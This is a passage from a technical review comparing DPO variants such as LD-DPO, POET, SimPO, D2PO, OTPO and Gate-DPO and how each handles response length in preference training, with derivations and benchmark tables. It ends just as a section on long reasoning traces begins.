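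with α between 0 and 1. Applied to both the trained and the reference model, this multiplies the log-ratio of every token past the shorter length by α. Setting α to 1 gives plain DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the tail of the longer response. Liu and colleagues justify the method with the mistaken 1/π argument, but it doesn't depend on that, since damping the tail reduces the length-gap term in any case.

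Their experiments put several corrections into one setup. They trained six models on UltraFeedback, starting from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, length-controlled (%) | Tokens per answer | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 38.3 | 326 | 69.2 |
| DPO | 40.2 | 393 | 68.9 |
| R-DPO | 41.1 | 318 | 68.5 |
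| SamPO | 40.8 | 368 | 69.2 |
| SimPO | 39.1 | 374 | 68.0 |
| LD-DPO | 44.0 | 308 | 69.6 |

LD-DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate for all six models, and its answers were 8 to 39 per cent shorter than DPO's. The comparison favours it somewhat, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of α but report only one setting for each of the other methods. Damping only the chosen responses gave the Llama model a win rate of 43.4 per cent, and damping only the rejected ones gave 42.2 per cent, so the length gap seems to matter in both directions.

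The benchmark averages hardly moved. The largest drop that DPO caused in any of the six models was half a point, although single tests moved more. DPO lowered the score of the Llama-3 base model on ProofWriter, a test of logical deduction, from 52.8 to 48.9, and LD-DPO brought it back to 51.4. At these lengths, then, ordinary DPO on mixed data does little general damage, and a correction for length has little to restore. (Developers have since used LD-DPO on much longer reasoning traces.)

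The best α was 0.3 for Llama-2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Liu and colleagues infer that more capable models are less sensitive to length, though three models can hardly establish this. It seems safer to infer, as they also do, that ignoring the tail of a response altogether loses information, because some of what makes the response better or worse lies there.

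Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, do cut the tail off altogether. Their method, POET, truncates the longer response to the length of the shorter one and then applies the ordinary loss:

$$m_{\text{POET}} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{k} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} \; - \; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{k} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

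This margin, which is the same as that of LD-DPO with α at 0, raised the length-controlled win rate of a Mistral 7B base model from 12.9 to 24.7 per cent and that of a Llama-3 base model from 16.9 to 28.4. Instruction-tuned models gained less. The length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 65.9 to 70.4 per cent, but its raw win rate fell by five points and its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of technical questions, fell by seven. Its answers also became a fifth shorter.

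Xiao and colleagues also ran a test that helps separate the two effects of length. In some runs, they cut both responses in each pair to a fixed share of their original lengths, which made them shorter but still unequal in length. In others, they first made the two responses equally long, then cut both further. The figures are length-controlled win rates, in per cent, for the Mistral base model trained with DPO.

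| Share of tokens kept | Lengths left unequal | Lengths made equal first |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14.1 | 23.5 |
| 50% | 17.2 | 24.9 |
| 75% | 16.2 | 26.7 |
| 100% | 12.9 | 24.7 |

Making the lengths equal added 7 to 12 points at every share. Cutting equally long responses to a quarter of their length changed the result by only about one point. If greater total length were harming these runs, the cut should have helped noticeably, unless the loss of text offset the benefit of shorter responses.

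The formula for the margin explains why shortening alone did so little. The total-length term is proportional to $\bar L$ and the length-gap term to $N - M$. Cutting both responses to a quarter divides both terms by four (if the averages per token stay the same), so the gap distorts the margin by the same proportion as before. The experiment is good evidence that the length gap matters more than total length for chat responses of a few hundred tokens, but going from 400 tokens to 100 is a small change compared with going from 400 to 10,000.

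POET probably does more than correct for length. Adding it to SimPO, which already averages over tokens, raised the Mistral model's win rate from 20.0 to 24.2 per cent, whereas adding SamPO left it almost unchanged at 19.6. Xiao and colleagues attribute the extra gain to a stronger training signal on the opening tokens, where models are least certain and a mistake affects everything after it. In a safety test, POET raised the share of harmful requests that the Mistral model answered safely from 45.2 to 82.1 per cent, which fits this explanation because safe and unsafe answers usually differ from the first few words.

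Xiao and colleagues prove that training on equal-length openings can lead to the same optimal policy as training on whole responses. Their proof includes the expected value of what follows each opening, but POET leaves that value out because nobody can compute it directly. Leaving it out works if the better response is already better at the point where it is cut. To test this, they had a model complete the truncated responses and scored the results with a reward model. The original ranking stayed the same in 91 to 98 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset. In one setting where it stayed the same in 94 per cent, POET lowered SimPO's win rate by 2.8 points.

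Reasoning traces often violate this condition, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge for tasks where the final answer determines which response is preferred. If the rejected proof has 8,000 tokens and goes wrong at token 6,000, while the chosen proof is correct and has 5,000 tokens, POET would cut the rejected proof before its error and train the model to make 5,000 tokens of sound reasoning less likely. SamPO would keep some of the faulty tokens, and LD-DPO would keep all of them at reduced weight.

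### What remains when the lengths are equal

In SamPO, LD-DPO and POET, the shorter length $k$ decides which tokens to drop or damp. If both responses have $L$ tokens, then $k = L$. SamPO samples every token, LD-DPO has no tail to damp and POET has nothing to cut. All three margins are then identical to DPO's:

$$N = M = k = L \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; m_{\text{SamPO}} = m_{\text{LD-DPO}} = m_{\text{POET}} = m$$

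R-DPO's extra term is also zero in this case. Two examples from the derivation show the difference. In the first, the chosen response has 10,000 tokens and the rejected one 5,000, and every token has gained 0.01 nats, so the model has learned nothing about which response is better. In the second, both responses have 10,000 tokens, and each chosen token has gained 0.01 nats while each rejected token has lost 0.01. The table gives the value inside the logistic function, where β is 5 for the averaged loss and 0.1 for the others.

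| Loss | Unequal lengths, nothing learned | Equal lengths, ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5 | 20 |
| R-DPO, ρ = 0.01 | 55 | 20 |
| LD-DPO, α = 0.5 | 2.5 | 20 |
| SamPO | 0 on average | 20 |
| POET | 0 | 20 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 0 | 0.1 |

R-DPO, LD-DPO, SamPO and POET all leave a pair of equally long responses as saturated as it is under DPO, so we can learn little about the total-length effect from experiments with these four corrections. If long pairs produce erratic gradients because both responses are long, these methods leave the cause in place when the responses are equally long. They reduce it when the lengths differ, since SamPO and POET treat a pair of 10,000 and 5,000 tokens much like a pair of 5,000-token responses.

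Correcting the length gap may still limit likelihood displacement. In the earlier entanglement calculation, with a cosine of 0.01 between tokens' gradients, DPO lowers the chosen response's probability if the rejected response is more than 99 tokens longer. In the same calculation, POET raises the chosen log-probability by $0.99\,Ck$, where $C$ is the step's scale factor, and SamPO does the same on average. Averaging raises it by $0.99\,C$. With all three methods, the chosen response gains probability whatever the length gap.

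### Averaging over tokens

Length-normalised DPO, or LN-DPO, divides each summed log-ratio by the number of tokens in its response:

$$m_{\text{LN}} = \frac{\beta}{N} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \; - \; \frac{\beta}{M} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \; = \; \beta\,(a_w - a_l)$$

Neither length appears in the final expression, so both effects disappear from the margin. *Limite 1B* and some other released models use this form.

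In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment* (2024), LN-DPO scored nearly the same as DPO with a KL divergence 26 per cent lower. This supports the view that averaging limits policy divergence, but the responses were only about 120 tokens long. If the KL figure is summed over the whole response, shorter answers could also account for part of the reduction. The nearly equal scores suggest that the extra divergence under DPO neither helped nor did much harm.

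SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, averages too, but also drops the reference model and requires the chosen response to win by at least a target γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{M} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Meng and colleagues recommend a γ between 0.5 and 1.5 for SimPO. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, shows that SimPO's gradient divides each response's term by its length and gives the chosen and rejected responses the same pair weight. *RainbowPO* (2024) points out that SimPO differs from DPO in three respects, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

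Meng and colleagues reported large gains for SimPO over DPO in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO scored 21.5 per cent against DPO's 15.1 with a Mistral 7B base model, and 32.1 against 26.8 with the instruction-tuned Mistral. Later comparisons are less favourable to SimPO. Liu and colleagues found it behind DPO on this measure for three of their six models. For Tulu2-13B, Lu and colleagues obtained a win rate of 7.8 per cent with SimPO, about half of DPO's. The model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 40.6 to 29.6 per cent, though its IFEval score rose by ten points. Averaging the log-probability therefore does not prevent capability loss, at least without a reference model.

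Meng and colleagues also removed parts of their loss one at a time. Removing the length normalisation did the most harm, and the model drifted towards longer and poorer text. This shows that a reference-free loss badly needs normalisation, but not how normalisation would affect DPO, whose sum includes a reference model. In the earlier example of a chosen response with 100 extra tokens, SimPO's unnormalised version would start training with that response 50 nats behind, whereas DPO starts both responses at zero.

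Lu and colleagues also found that an averaged loss can be unstable. SimPO's performance collapsed when they trained it for three passes with DPO's usual β of 0.1. The gradients in that run should have been small by the standards of the earlier worked example. But with β at 0.1, the pair weight falls below 1 per cent only when the two responses differ by more than 46 nats per token, which is practically unreachable. Almost every pair would therefore have kept contributing to the gradient for the whole run. If that is why it failed, steady moderate gradients were enough to ruin the model.

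### What averaging costs

As derived earlier, averaging gives a response of $L$ tokens an effective β of $\beta/L$. A β of 5 therefore acts like 0.04 at 120 tokens, which is close to the range normally used for DPO, but like 0.01 at 500 tokens and 0.0005 at 10,000. At 10,000 tokens, the weight of a pair fades only after 200 times as much change as under DPO with a β of 0.1. Training will usually stop long before that, so the learning rate and the number of steps must limit how far the model moves. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's KL divergence was low in practice, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of language models.

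The lower divergence of LN-DPO at 120 tokens may not carry over to reasoning traces. Raising β in proportion to length would make the weight of long pairs shrink sooner, but it would also turn the loss back into ordinary DPO if every response had the same length.

When the chosen and rejected responses differ in length, each has its own effective β. For example, if the rejected response has 5,000 tokens and the chosen response has 10,000, their effective βs are 0.001 and 0.0005. Training then pushes each rejected token down twice as hard as it pushes each chosen token up, whereas in DPO the two pushes are equal.

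The averaged loss also breaks the link with RLHF. If the reward is β times the average log-ratio instead of the whole one, plus a term $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{|y|\,\big(r(x,y) - c(x)\big)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response and $c(x)$ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution of the original KL-constrained problem has the same form without $|y|$. With β at 5, a response whose reward is 0.1 above $c(x)$ gains 10 nats if it has 500 tokens and 200 nats if it has 10,000. The policy departs further from the reference on long responses for the same difference in quality, which the original objective would not allow. R-DPO keeps the link, because its price on length is part of the reward. Whether a developer should care depends on how much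 the theoretical guarantee is worth in practice, given that finite training rarely reaches the optimum of any of these losses.

Averaging can also cause instability. A 2026 study of optimal reasoning length found that averaging within each response made online reinforcement learning less stable when response lengths varied widely. One likely reason is that a token in a 100-token response then has 100 times the weight of a token in a 10,000-token response, so a few short answers can strongly influence how the model treats individual tokens. The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed, since *VL Norm* reported steadier progress on its arithmetic puzzle from dividing each response's loss by its length than from using a constant divisor. DPO differs because it weights each pair and uses a fixed dataset, but averaging within each response would produce the same imbalance between tokens if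 the dataset mixed short answers with long traces.

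## Controlled comparisons of losses that reweight tokens or restrain the rejected response

Length normalisation and similar methods adjust DPO's loss for the number of tokens in a response. Other researchers attribute the instability to particular tokens, or to the push against the rejected response, and change those parts of the loss instead. If either explanation is right, averaging over length only treats a symptom. Most tests of these alternatives use chat answers and a few benchmarks, and almost all the evidence for each method comes from the people who proposed it.

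### Early tokens and a fixed total weight

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, compared three instruction-tuned models with their DPO-trained versions at each token position. The KL divergence was largest at the start of a response and shrank towards the end. They conclude that alignment depends mostly on the opening tokens, so their method, D2PO, discounts the later ones:

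$$m_{\text{D2PO}} = \beta \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} \; - \; \beta \sum_{t=0}^{M-1} \gamma^t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. A γ of 0.98 worked best.

The KL measurement has a simpler explanation. Shao and colleagues also found that models assign higher probabilities to later tokens, up to about 0.9. When one token already has most of the probability, the same change in the logits produces a smaller KL divergence. Training may therefore change the logits just as much at later tokens, even though the KL divergence is smaller there.

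Discounting also changes how the loss depends on length. The weights of $L$ tokens sum to $(1-\gamma^L)/(1-\gamma)$, which for $\gamma = 0.98$ is 49 at 200 tokens and 50 at 10,000. In the worked example, discounting cuts the margin between two traces of 10,000 tokens from 20 under DPO to 0.1, the same as under length-normalised DPO. D2PO removes nearly all of the total-length effect, and it also removes nearly all of the length-gap effect once both responses exceed a few hundred tokens. If D2PO works, it could be because early tokens matter more or because the total weight no longer grows with length.

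However, D2PO gives almost no weight to the rest of the response. About 90 per cent of the weight falls on the first 114 tokens. In the rejected proof that goes wrong at token 6,000, the faulty token has a weight of about $10^{-53}$.

Shao and colleagues also tried a γ slightly above 1, which favours later tokens, and it did worse than DPO. But this test changes the total weight as well as how it is distributed across positions, because a γ above 1 makes the total grow exponentially with response length. At a γ of 1.01, for example, 500 tokens would have the same total weight as about 14,000 tokens under DPO.

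They support the discount with a bound on how far a policy falls short of the best one. Write $w$ for the total weight, $H$ for the response length, $R$ for the largest possible reward per token, and $D$ for the average distance between the two policies' next-token distributions. The bound is

$$2R\,(H - w) + 2R\,w^2 D$$

For a fixed $D$, the bound is smallest when the total weight $w$ is $1/(2D)$, whatever the length. If $D$ is 0.01, $w$ is 50, which matches a γ of 0.98. At 10,000 tokens, the bound is then $19{,}950R$, barely below the $20{,}000R$ that holds for any two policies, so it is of little use for long traces.

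The experiments used UltraFeedback prompts, responses of at most 2,048 tokens and β at 0.1 for both DPO and D2PO. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, after training on pairs of the models' own answers:

| Model | DPO | SamPO | SimPO | D2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 47.6 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 53.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.4 | 55.2 | 58.4 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-NeMo 12B | 53.3 | 53.0 | 55.0 | 62.1 |

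SamPO, which corrects for the length difference between the two responses in a pair but still gives long pairs more weight, improved on DPO for only one of the three models. SimPO and D2PO, which both also remove the effect of total length, improved on it for all three. This suggests total length may matter even in chat answers, although SimPO also drops the reference model, which could explain some of its gain. With the dataset's original responses, D2PO scored 2 to 5 points higher than DPO, while SimPO's win rate with the Llama model fell to 0.8 per cent.

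Shao and colleagues also plotted the loss of 1,000 pairs against the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses. During DPO training, the loss was larger when the chosen response was longer. The margin formula gives this result when both responses have lost probability. Pairs with a longer chosen response then keep a high pair weight, so training keeps promoting long answers. D2PO reduced the imbalance. If DPO overestimated long chosen responses, as Lu and colleagues argue, one would expect the loss to be smaller for these pairs.

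### Which tokens, or how many

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, propose OTPO, which weights a token by how well it matches the other response. Optimal transport is a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Here, the cost $M_{ij}$ of matching chosen token $i$ with rejected token $j$ is the distance between their hidden embeddings in the model's last layer. OTPO looks for the matching Γ that minimises

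$$\sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij} M_{ij} + \epsilon_1 \sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij} \log \Gamma_{ij} + \epsilon_2 \Big[\mathrm{KL}(\Gamma \mathbf{1}, \mathbf{1}) + \mathrm{KL}(\Gamma^{\top} \mathbf{1}, \mathbf{1})\Big]$$

The cost term favours matches between similar tokens, the $\epsilon_1$ term spreads the matches out, and the $\epsilon_2$ term keeps each token's weight near 1, its value in DPO. Each token's weight is its total share of Γ, rescaled so that the weights in each response add up to $k$, the length of the shorter response. Li and colleagues reason that the content two answers share is likely to be the part that answers the question.

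Their ablation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback separates the choice of tokens from the total weight. The figures are length-controlled win rates, in per cent.

| Total weight | Uniform weights | Transport weights |
|---|---|---|
| Each response keeps its own length | 48.1 (DPO) | 48.5 |
| Both responses get the shorter length | 52.6 | 53.4 (OTPO) |

Equalising the totals accounts for 4.5 of the 5.2 points that OTPO gains over DPO. Choosing tokens by transport adds 0.4 points on its own and 0.8 once the totals are equal. Most of this token-weighting method's benefit therefore comes from correcting the length gap. OTPO's gains over DPO were smaller in other tests, at 1.7 points for the same model on another dataset, HelpSteer2, and 0.5 to 1.0 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

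In another variant, Li and colleagues left the transport weights unscaled, so their total varied from pair to pair. The win rate reached only 26.4 per cent, compared with 22.9 before preference training. They blame overly aggressive updates caused by the fluctuating total, and plot gradient norms during training to illustrate the fluctuations. If they are right, this would be rare direct evidence that gradient volatility does harm. But the model may instead have learned too little, since its answers stayed close to their original length, whereas DPO made them 14 per cent longer.

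The chosen responses in these data were on average 29 tokens shorter than the rejected ones, so a preference for length in the data can't explain the longer answers under DPO. Li and colleagues also plotted estimated log-probability against response length and found a gentler slope under OTPO than under DPO, which they interpret as a more stable reward estimate. If the estimate uses OTPO's weights, some flattening is unavoidable, because these weights shrink the contribution of the longer response.

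OTPO derives a token's weight from the two responses, whereas Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, derive it from the training run itself. They treat each token's implicit reward as a true value $r_t^*$ plus noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$, and look for credits $c_t$ that make the weighted sum as steady as possible without shrinking the signal. Minimising $\sum_t c_t^2 \sigma_t^2$ while holding $\sum_t c_t |r_t^*|$ fixed gives

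$$c_t \propto \frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

A token should therefore count for more if its reward is large and reliable. Neither the reward's size nor its reliability is observable, so Zhao and colleagues instead use the current size of the token's implicit reward and the entropy of the reference model's prediction at that position. A small network, trained alongside the language model, turns these two numbers into a credit for the token. They then rescale the credits to average 1 within each response.

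To motivate the continual updating, they tracked token rewards through a DPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Only 56 per cent of the tokens with the largest rewards early in training were still in that group late in training. The correlation between the noise in one token's reward and the noise in the next was below 0.05. This supports the earlier assumption that random drift makes the margin grow roughly with the square root of length, though a slight correlation across thousands of tokens would still matter.

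With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and pairs labelled by the reward model ArmoRM, DPO had a raw win rate of 40.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and Se-DPO had 50.6. Freezing the credits after the first few per cent of training reduced Se-DPO's rate to 41.2. Se-DPO's answers were 21 per cent longer than DPO's, but its advantage was similar under length control, at 47.4 per cent against 38.2. The longer answers are unsurprising, because credits that average 1 leave both length effects in place.

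Se-DPO also seems to conflict with Im and colleagues' findings, because giving more credit to tokens with larger log-ratios would increase the influence of outliers such as full stops and line breaks. The entropy signal may partly correct for this. Zhao and colleagues argue that noisy rewards occur in early training, but Im and colleagues found their outliers in finished models.

### When only a few tokens differ

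OTPO gives more weight to what the two responses share. Fodeh and colleagues work with structured records that may differ in a single label, and they assume instead that shared tokens dilute the signal. They built 60 per cent of their pairs from errors the SFT model made on held-out data, and the rest from ambiguities that experts identified.

Their concern is that the margin can improve while the correct label itself becomes less probable. TAB-PO keeps DPO's loss and adds a supervised term, called a barrier, for chosen tokens whose probability is below a threshold τ:

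$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAB-PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{\sum_{t} g_t \big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})\big]}{\max\big(1, \sum_t g_t\big)}\right]$$

Here $g_t$ is 1 for a token below the threshold and 0 otherwise. Fodeh and colleagues tracked the gradient and found that a larger share reached the tokens that decide labels and links than under other DPO variants.

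The TAB-PO experiments used six Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and two datasets, PV-Miner (clinical communications) and SciERC (scientific texts). The measure was F1, which combines the share of correct items found with the share of found items that are correct. On PV-Miner's detailed labels, the 8B Llama model scored 74.5 after SFT, 75.8 after DPO and 80.6 after TAB-PO. Across both datasets, TAB-PO beat the best of six other DPO variants in 39 of 42 comparisons.

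One of those variants, DPOP, penalises any fall in the probability of the whole chosen response, and scored 75.6 in the same test. This penalty may not protect individual labels, because the total probability can stay level while a label loses probability and routine punctuation gains it. IPO collapsed to 6.3 on the same measure but behaved normally on SciERC. IPO's gradient grows with the distance from a target margin, and PV-Miner outputs vary a lot in length, but the comparison does not establish whether length caused the collapse.

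The barrier also gives the model extra supervised training on correct answers. A fair control would apply the same term to all chosen tokens, to test whether limiting it to the improbable ones matters. Fodeh and colleagues did find that a weaker barrier, or a threshold that was too high or too low, reduced the gains.

Longer outputs would weaken the barrier relative to the DPO part of the loss, because the barrier averages over the tokens it selects while the DPO part sums over all tokens. In the aligned case, going from 200 to 10,000 tokens makes the DPO gradient 50 times as large at the start of training, so the barrier's relative strength would fall to one-fiftieth of what it was unless a developer raised λ.

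### Abilities after reweighting

Shao and colleagues measured retained ability on eight benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and common sense, while Li and colleagues used five. The table gives averages, which can be compared only within a row.

| Model | Before | DPO | SimPO | SamPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, tested by Shao and colleagues | 60.6 | 59.5 | 57.9 | – | 60.6 (D2PO) |
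| Gemma-2 9B, tested by Shao and colleagues | 67.9 | 64.0 | 64.8 | – | 68.0 (D2PO) |
| Llama-3 8B, tested by Li and colleagues | 66.7 | 65.7 | 65.4 | 63.9 | 63.9 (OTPO) |

In these runs, DPO lowered the average score by up to four points, while D2PO did not lower it. Scores on some individual tests still fell under both methods. The Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.5 to 70.5 per cent with DPO and to 72.0 per cent with D2PO. Gemma's IFEval score fell from 71.9 to 60.1 with DPO, but only to 71.2 with D2PO.

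OTPO and SamPO both reduced the model's ability more than DPO did, and by equal amounts. Both give the chosen and rejected responses equal total weight, which seems a likelier cause than the choice of tokens. Much of the loss was on GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 75.6 to about 70.5 per cent under both methods. Shorter answers alone don't explain the drop, because SimPO produced even shorter answers and scored 75.1 per cent. This result contradicts Lu and colleagues' finding that SamPO protected GSM8K accuracy when every chosen response was shorter than the rejected one. In Li and colleagues' three other settings, no method changed the average score by more than one point, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the model and data.

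Zhao and colleagues did not test the same abilities, but they used MT-Bench, in which a language model scores answers out of 10 in eight equally sized categories. The 8B model scored lower with Se-DPO than with DPO under both sets of labels, at 6.9 against 8.2 with ArmoRM and 7.4 against 8.0 with a different labelling model. With the second set of labels, Se-DPO scored above 9 for writing, role-play, science and humanities, but only 4.5 for reasoning, 4.6 for coding and 3.9 for mathematics.

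The paper doesn't break down DPO's score by category, but to average 8.0 overall, DPO must have averaged at least 4.5 in reasoning, coding and mathematics, even with a perfect 10 in the other five categories. Se-DPO averaged 4.3 in those three. It therefore did worse than DPO in the subjects that long reasoning traces are meant to improve, although it won more often on open-ended prompts.

### Holding back the rejected response

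Token weighting leaves the push against the rejected response in place. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken that push only when the rejected response is already improbable, which is where the squeezing effect should be worst. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a gate $g$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gate-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s_\theta(x,y_w) - g\,\beta\, s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(p - \tau)\big)$$

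Here $p$ is either the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities or their tenth percentile. Training treats $g$ as a constant, so the model cannot lower the loss by changing the gate. With α at 50 and τ at 0.10, the geometric-mean version can shrink the push against the rejected response to 0.7 per cent of its normal size. The percentile version uses a τ of 0.005 and never shrinks the push below 44 per cent. The gate also makes the margin grow more slowly as the rejected response loses probability, so the pair weight stays higher and training keeps pushing up the chosen response.

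The main comparison used Pythia-410M and 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. The figures are changes in log-probability, in nats, relative to the SFT model.

| Loss | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after a longer SFT stage | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
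| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Gate-DPO almost eliminated the loss of probability on unrelated responses and reversed likelihood displacement, although the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew less. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, a longer SFT stage, slowed the decline in their own experiments but did not protect the chosen responses here. Cal-DPO, which pulls implicit rewards towards a fixed target, did nearly as well as Gate-DPO without singling out improbable responses.

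DPO-Shift reduces the rejected term on the same schedule for every pair. It helped very little in a test by other researchers. But they used it only as a baseline for a competing method, on a small model trained for five or six passes, so the result is weak evidence about whether DPO-Shift works.

Mouiche and Bahi also tested gating on models of up to 7 billion parameters and report that it consistently raised the probability of chosen responses. Pairwise judgements also favoured the gated models' answers. The higher probabilities are weak evidence about retained ability, since Im and colleagues found that probability and retained ability do not move together.

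The entanglement condition shows how restraint on the rejected side relates to length. If a factor $f$ multiplies the rejected term, the change in the chosen log-probability becomes

$$\Delta \log \pi^+ \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - f\,\langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right)$$

With the earlier cosine of 0.01 between any two tokens' gradients, the chosen response gains probability as long as $fM < N + 99$. For long traces, the rejected response can therefore be up to about $1/f$ times as long as the chosen one before the chosen one starts to lose probability. It can be about 5 per cent longer when $f$ is 0.95, and about twice as long when $f$ is 0.5. Down-weighting the rejected response can thus partly correct for a length gap, even if it was designed for another purpose.

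Chen and colleagues' method, AdaDPO, restores the balance by strengthening the chosen side by up to a factor of two. In this calculation, that gives the same tolerance as halving the rejected side. But balancing the two sides was not enough for long responses, so Chen and colleagues also had to replace the method's summed log-ratios with per-token averages.

Gate-DPO's threshold avoids that problem because it uses a typical token's probability rather than the whole response's. But the gate may hardly ever act on reasoning traces. In the earlier example of a 10,000-token trace with 9,000 tokens at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.92. The trace's log-probability would have to fall by about 22,000 nats to bring that mean down to 0.10, whereas with β at 0.1 the pair weight is negligible once the two log-ratios differ by 46 nats. Short samples from a capable model are also far above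 the threshold. The gate suits text to which the model assigns low probability from the start, which probably includes other people's dialogue when the model is small.

A limit on the whole response behaves in the opposite way. Mouiche and Bahi show on paper that their gate can be combined with Bounded DPO, or BDPO, which limits the influence of the rejected response. One way to set such a limit is to replace the trained model's probability in the rejected term with an equal mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities. The rejected term then becomes

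$$\beta \log\left(\tfrac{1}{2} e^{s} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $s$ is the rejected response's summed log-ratio. However far $s$ falls, the logarithm cannot go below −0.69. The push on the rejected response is proportional to $e^s/(1+e^s)$, which is under 1 per cent once $s$ reaches −5. That takes a fall of 0.025 nats per token for a response of 200 tokens, but only 0.0005 for one of 10,000. Long rejected responses would lose almost all their influence after a tiny change, while the chosen response could continue to gain probability.

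### What the rival diagnoses predict

The explanations lead to different predictions about length. If a few tokens cause the instability, a long response should be less stable only if it contains more of them. Averaging over tokens would reduce their weight, but it would reduce the weight of useful tokens equally. A single decisive token in a response of 10,000 would have one ten-thousandth of the weight. If the instability comes from pushing down the probability of the rejected response, limiting that push should help even when both responses are short and equally long. If it comes from the size of the sum over tokens, holding the total weight constant should help regardless of which tokens receive it.

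OTPO's ablation suggests that the number of tokens matters more than which tokens are chosen, at least for the length gap. TAB-PO provides the best evidence that the choice matters, using data where a few tokens are known to decide whether the answer is correct. Gate-DPO changes where probability goes without fixing the total, but its results concern likelihoods more than abilities. D2PO changes both the position of the weight and its total, so its results fit two explanations equally well. A loss that spread a fixed total weight of 50 evenly over the response would separate them.

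Most of these methods do not remove the effect of total length. For two responses of the same length, the table shows the largest total weight on each.

| Loss | 200 tokens | 10,000 tokens | What determines a token's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 200 | 10,000 | Uniform |
| D2PO, γ = 0.98 | 49 | 50 | Position |
| OTPO | 200 | 10,000 | Similarity to the other response |
| Se-DPO | 200 | 10,000 | Size and reliability of its reward |
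| TAB-PO, preference part | 200 | 10,000 | Uniform |
| Gate-DPO | 200 | 10,000 | On the rejected side, the response's typical token probability |

In the worked example, two traces of 10,000 tokens would therefore have the same margin under OTPO and Se-DPO as under DPO. TAB-PO's barrier does not change this margin, and neither does Gate-DPO's gate while it is open. If the size of the sum destabilises training on long traces, only D2PO of the five would prevent this, by giving almost no weight to tokens after the first few hundred.

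## Experiments on long reasoning traces and reports

Most of the comparisons so far used answers of a few hundred tokens. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 applied preference training to much longer text, such as reasoning traces, research reports and transcripts of work with a solver. Plain DPO did serious damage in some of these studies, but in others the researchers detected none.

### DPO and LD-DPO on the same traces

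Tian and colleagues ran the closest test of the claim. They trained DeepDistill-32B once with DPO and once with LD-DPO, the variant that gives less weight to the tokens in the longer response beyond the length of the shorter one. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, wrote all the responses. For each question, the chosen response was R1's best answer and the rejected response was its worst, which also had to fail an automatic check.

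There were about 67,600 questions before a final cleaning of the mathematics problems. About 40 per cent were mathematics, a third were programming and 6 per cent were instruction-following. The traces averaged several thousand tokens, and the training code accepted sequences of up to 32,000 tokens. Both runs made one pass through the data in batches of 32, or at most about 2,100 steps, with a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. LD-DPO's damping factor α was 0.3. The table gives scores in per cent.

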